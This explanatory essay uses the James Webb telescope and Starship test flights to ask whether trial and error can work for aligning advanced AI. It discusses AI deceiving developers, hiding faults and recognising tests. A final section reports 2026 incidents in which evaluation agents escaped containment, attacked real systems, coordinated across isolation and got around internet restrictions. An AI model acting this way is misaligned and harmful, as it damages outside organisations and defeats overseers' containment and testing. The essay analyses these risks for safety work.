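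## When only one attempt is possible: a space telescope and the deployment of advanced AI

When a start-up fails, its investors lose their money but can still back the next one. Cheap labor helps much less when a failure does damage far beyond the money spent on the attempt or, in a few cases, prevents any further attempts.

### The cost of a failure

Suppose each trial costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure also does damage $D$. The expected cost of a success is then

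$$\frac{c+(1-p)D}{p}.$$

With $p$ = 10% and $c$ = 1, a success takes ten trials on average. If failures do no damage, it costs 10. If each failure does 100 units of damage, the nine failures add 900, and the total is 910. Several changes could bring that total down:

| Change | Expected cost of a success |
|---|---|
| None | 910 |
| Trials become free | 900 |
| Better judgment raises $p$ to 20% | 405 |
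| Containment cuts the damage to 10 per failure | 100 |

Free trials save almost nothing here. Judgment saves far more, and containment saves the most. Judgment would have to raise $p$ to just over 50% to save as much as containment does.

Averages are less useful when a failure can be permanent. If each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 trials is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Running the trials side by side doesn't help if one disaster ends them all. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability $p$, brings ruin with probability $r$, and otherwise changes nothing. Someone who keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed with probability

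$$\frac{p}{p+r}.$$

If each trial carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of succeeding before ruin, even with unlimited trials, is 91% when a tenth of trials succeed but only 9% when one in a thousand does. Long shots are therefore very bad bets when failure can mean ruin, although they are where running many trials would otherwise help most.

A good safety record doesn't help much either. If each trial carried a 3% risk of ruin, 100 trials in a row would still go safely about 5% of the time, so a record of 100 safe trials can't confidently rule out that risk.

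### The value of waiting

In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible step is worth less than its average payoff suggests, because whoever takes it can no longer act on what they learn later. Suppose a dam is equally likely to earn a region $100 million, if the valley has little other value, or lose it $80 million, if the valley proves valuable. Building now earns $10 million on average. But if a study will settle the valley's value, the region can wait and build only if that value is low, which earns $50 million on average. The region should wait as long as the delay costs less than the $40 million difference, which is called the option value of waiting.

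The value of waiting depends on the step being hard to undo. If the region could limit its loss to $10 million by removing the dam, building at once would earn $45 million on average, and waiting would be worth only $5 million more. The value also depends on information arriving in the meantime. A region that waits without commissioning a study gains nothing, and some facts can be learned only by building something. Engineers who get one attempt at the real thing therefore look for cheaper tests that let them learn part of the answer in advance.

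### The James Webb Space Telescope

In December 2021 NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope toward a point about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, too far for astronauts to repair it. Its mirror is 6.5 meters wide and sits behind a sunshield the size of a tennis court. When planning began in the 1990s, the largest available rocket had room for a payload only 4.6 meters wide, so the telescope had to travel folded and open in space.

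The independent review board for the James Webb Space Telescope called space a "one strike and you're out business" (NASA, 2018). *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans et al., 2022) counts 344 single points of failure, meaning items with no backup whose failure would probably have meant losing the telescope. These involved 178 release devices that had to let go on command, and 107 such devices held the sunshield's layers in place. The Mars mission that landed in 2012 had 75 single points of failure, according to testimony to Congress by Young (2018), who chaired the review board.

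Engineers couldn't rehearse the whole unfolding. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), an audit for Congress, explains that the assembled telescope was too large to unfold in a chamber that reproduced the conditions of space. The engineers therefore divided the problem:

- They tested individual parts in simulated space conditions.
- They ran the mirror and instruments in a vacuum chamber in Houston for several weeks.
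- They unfolded the sunshield several times at a factory in California, at ordinary temperature and pressure.
- They used computer models for what they couldn't test.

Assembling and testing the telescope in this way took about ten years and revealed serious faults. Workers had left the lock nuts on the sunshield's covers a little loose so that the bolts wouldn't snag the fabric, and loud noise in one test shook some of the nuts off. In late 2019 one of the release devices failed, so its supplier redesigned it and the team tested the new version before launch.

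Each of these was an ordinary cycle of trial and correction on one part of a project that would get only one launch. But testing the parts couldn't reveal everything about the whole. The review board complained that no simulator covered the entire telescope, and that some of the partial simulators were too crude for operators to practice dealing with faults.

### Why NASA stopped testing

A year before the Webb telescope launched, NASA had to decide whether to test the unfolding of its sunshield one more time. None of the earlier tests had gone entirely to plan, which was a reason to keep testing until one did. Two NASA engineers who reviewed the question, Jesse Leitner and Tupper Hyde, concluded that another test would almost certainly raise the risk of a failure in space. They recount their reasoning in *How NASA Decided Webb Was Ready* (Aerospace America, 2022).

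One reason was that the sunshield's thin material degraded with repeated folding and handling, so each test slightly wore down the only sunshield they had. Each test also took weeks of preparation and gave tired people more chances to make mistakes.

The other reason was gravity. On the ground the huge, flexible structure sagged, and pulleys and rails could support it only at certain points. Gravity therefore caused some faults in the tests that would never occur in space. More dangerously, it could also hide faults. It might pull tight a cable that would be slack in orbit, so the sunshield could unfold perfectly in California and jam in space. As with a drug screen of low predictive validity, repeating the test wouldn't have removed this error.

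The remaining risk was hard to quantify. Kalia and colleagues estimated, on deliberately cautious assumptions, that each release device would work with a probability between 0.9994 and 0.9996. If failures were independent, the chance that all 178 would work was between 90% and 93%. Leitner and Hyde estimated a 0.1% to 2% chance that some overlooked interaction would block a deployment and end the mission. The two estimates cover different risks, and the single launch couldn't confirm either, because success was likely under both.

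Testing alone couldn't have shown that the release devices were reliable enough. To keep the chance of any release failure below 2%, each device could fail no more than about once in 8,800 firings, and demonstrating this would have taken about 26,000 firings without a failure. The engineers instead simulated how variations in the wire and the current would affect a device, and used factory records of how often workers made mistakes and inspectors missed them. They also designed the telescope with some margin, so that it could still do its job if it ended up slightly too warm or misaligned.

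The telescope was stable between steps of its unfolding, so operators could stop to examine the data and think before sending the next command. A spacecraft landing on Mars can't pause like this on its way down. The telescope team had also written 207 contingency plans. National Geographic reported that when some motors ran slightly warm early on, the team dealt with the problem and carried on.

Everything deployed, and the telescope was fully in service by July 2022. By the 2021 audit, the cost had reached $9.7 billion, 95% above the 2009 plan. The launch came 90 months late, according to GAO's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021). Caution does not explain all of the overrun and delay. Kalia and colleagues cite an estimate that human errors alone, such as cleaning valves with the wrong solvent, added $600 million and 18 months.

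### Starship's test flights

SpaceX has developed its Starship rocket in nearly the opposite way, by flying unfinished versions and seeing what breaks. Starship consists of a booster and a spacecraft, both meant to be reusable. Early flights ended with the spacecraft in flames, exploding at splashdown or breaking up in midair (DW, 2026). In January 2025, SpaceX lost the first of a new series of spacecraft on the way up but caught the booster at the launch pad with mechanical arms (Michigan Public, 2025).

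SpaceX also damages its own vehicles on purpose. For the eleventh flight, it left heat-shield tiles off some of the hottest parts of the spacecraft to find out how much loss it could tolerate (Scientific American, *SpaceX’s Starship Succeeds in Final Test Flight of 2025*, 2025). For the thirteenth, in July 2026, it painted some tiles white to imitate missing ones, and the spacecraft released satellites with cameras that photographed the heat shield. SpaceX said it got all the heat-shield data it needed (Fortune, 2026).

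SpaceX intends to build many Starships, so it can use what it learns from losing one to improve the next. NASA couldn't do this with its telescope because it had only one, which had taken decades to build. Starship also flies in real conditions, so SpaceX can learn things about the heat of reentry that it couldn't learn from testing parts.

Even so, engineers learn from a failed flight only about the stages the vehicle reached. Scientific American's *SpaceX's Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results* reports that suspected propellant leaks sent the spacecraft into a spin and it burned up, so SpaceX lost much of the reentry data it wanted. If a spacecraft has an 80% chance of surviving the climb and then an 80% chance of reaching reentry under control, only 64% of flights will test the heat shield properly. Fixing early faults is therefore worth more than it seems, because every later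 flight is more likely to provide data on the later stages.

SpaceX has also limited the damage from each failure. The test flights carry no crew, and many have carried dummy satellites or real ones that were meant to burn up. SpacePolicyOnline's *Successful Flight for Starship IFT-13* (2026) reports that SpaceX caught boosters on the fifth, seventh and eighth flights but stopped trying while it introduced new versions. Stopping was probably wise. When a redesigned version first flew in May 2026, the booster's engines failed to relight, according to the space newsletter Payload. An engine failure over the ocean destroys a booster, but the same failure during a catch could also wreck the launch tower. Before SpaceX could learn from its failures, someone there had to foresee which ones the company could withstand.

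### How trial and error could fail with advanced AI

Some researchers think deploying a sufficiently powerful AI will be more like launching the telescope than testing Starship, because a serious mistake could be permanent. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes how the usual engineering loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it could fail.

Wentworth's concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people actually want. He reasons that if the loop works for alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway, because companies already fix the faults they can see. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore concentrate on cases where it fails. He describes several ways it could:

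- An AI's abilities might increase so suddenly that the first dangerous version has to be right.
- An AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers, so that watching it reveals no fault.
- Developers might train an AI to hide faults. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, so they write software that fails silently. Something similar happened in an experiment in which people judged whether a robot hand had grasped a ball. The AI learned to hold the hand in front of the ball, so that it looked as if it had.
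- Developers might not know what to look for. An AI could design a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody might think to ask whether it could easily become a bomb.
- Developers might be unable to measure what they want. They can test which arguments persuade a voter, but it is much harder to test which ones help him work out what he would want on reflection.

Trials can also miss faults that take years to appear. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but laboratory tests couldn't have revealed the harm it did over decades of use.

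The third danger is the most relevant to search. A developer who tries many training methods and keeps the one with the fewest visible faults may select a method that removes faults or one that conceals them. The more methods the developer tries, the more likely it is that one of them conceals faults well. Gravity made tests of the telescope's sunshield misleading, but the sunshield could not deliberately hide its faults, as an advanced AI might.

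### Feedback comes in degrees

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it treats trial and error as either working or failing, when feedback can be better or worse and the difficulty of the problem is unknown. Training on people's reactions hides some faults but removes others, so it might still turn failure into success if the problem is only moderately hard.

Wentworth replied that this middle range is very narrow, because ordinary commercial testing will solve the problem if it is easy, and somewhat more testing won't be enough if it is hard. He also put the probability that relying on trial and error to align advanced AI will fail at close to 1. His examples show how trial and error could break down, but they don't justify a figure that high, which depends on how common and severe each failure would be.

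Another commenter suggested that the real danger is irreversible catastrophe, however fast AI develops, and Wentworth agreed. Trial and error only helps if it finds a solution before the deadline. If each redesign has a 20% chance of solving the problem, five attempts would give a 67% chance of success and two would give 36%. The commenter added that the problem keeps changing as AI becomes more capable, so the lessons of one attempt may not apply to the next.

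As the telescope illustrates, people can learn from earlier failures even when only one real attempt is possible. Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) makes the same argument about advanced AI, in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that it will probably end in catastrophe. Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but he argued that they can first build small models of the ways alignment goes wrong and test their methods on those. He thought the bigger difficulty was institutional, since nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it goes ahead. NASA, by contrast, could delay the telescope for years without worrying that a rival would launch a worse one first.

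Researchers can also restate some hard problems in a testable form. For example, they have studied how to get a model to reveal what it knows when its developers can't check the answer. One person proposes a method and another looks for a case where it would fail, so they can reject bad ideas without building a dangerous AI. Work on reading a model's internal processes could also help by making hidden faults visible. These methods resemble the tests of the telescope's parts, except that for AI, nobody has a complete list of the parts.

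### An argument about careful iteration

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms imagined a very cautious project that starts with an AI equivalent to a thousand fast, brilliant people. The developers have trained the AI to accept correction, though imperfectly. They can read its reasoning, and they set traps to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Harms asked whether they could gradually improve it until it accepted correction reliably.

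He guessed that a sudden jump in ability had a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%.$$

Harms described this as thinking out loud, and the answer is very sensitive to his guesses. Halving all three risks would raise it to 43%. He and Wentworth both expected such a project to fail, but they disagreed about whether anyone could know that in advance.

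Wentworth objected that training rewards an AI only for what it produces, so an AI that seems to search its own mind for bad intentions may merely have learned to write as if it did. Harms replied by comparing the developers to a teacher who wants to know whether a student understands algebra. The student might have memorized tricks or be cheating, but the teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for explanations, and each test adds some evidence. Wentworth answered that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually measure the wrong thing.

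The earlier formula for unit tests shows where Harms and Wentworth disagree. Passing a test multiplies the odds that a system is safe by $t/f$, where $t$ is the chance that a safe system passes and $f$ is the chance that an unsafe one does. If an unsafe system passes half as often as a safe one, passing ten independent tests multiplies the odds by about a thousand. If an unsafe system can recognize every test and behave as a safe one would, $f$ equals $t$, and no number of passes is evidence of safety. Harms's case requires tests that an unsafe AI would sometimes fail, and Wentworth doubts that developers can tell whether they have such tests.

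### Agents that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to be contained, but they attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating and about 700 of them joined the attack.

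Anthropic had similar failures. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organizations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest incident was in April.

These trials were meant to be harmless, so both companies could run many of them. In the cost formula, they had wrongly treated $D$ as close to zero. This kind of mistake is more likely to matter when many agents run at once. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of getting out, the chance that at least one did would be 70%. Agents that share what they find, as these did, may be even harder to contain.

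Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until late August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

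This supports the case for trial and error. The faults appeared while the models were still in testing, outsiders investigated, and the companies had time to respond. Engineers could study in detail a containment failure that had seemed theoretical a few years earlier.

But the feedback was slow. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16. Anthropic's disclosure came about three months after its earliest breach. These delays were tolerable because the damage was limited, but similar delays might not be with a more capable system.

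METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. This is also a problem for anyone who relies on tests, because an agent that investigates how it is tested may find a way to pass without doing what the test is meant to measure.

The repairs did not fully hold either. On September 20, according to Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Optimists can reasonably see this as another fault found and corrected, while pessimists can reply that OpenAI had just spent weeks on the problem and still hadn't blocked the route the agent used.

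The incidents barely test Wentworth's harder cases. The victim of a break-in is likely to notice it, but if an AI successfully hid its faults, there would be no incident to investigate. Known cases are therefore a biased sample and will tend to make trial and error look better than it is.

Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports such a delay if the company uses the time to learn something. It applies even more strongly when a developer plans to publish a model's parameters, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A company can at least withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although it can't undo what the model has already done.
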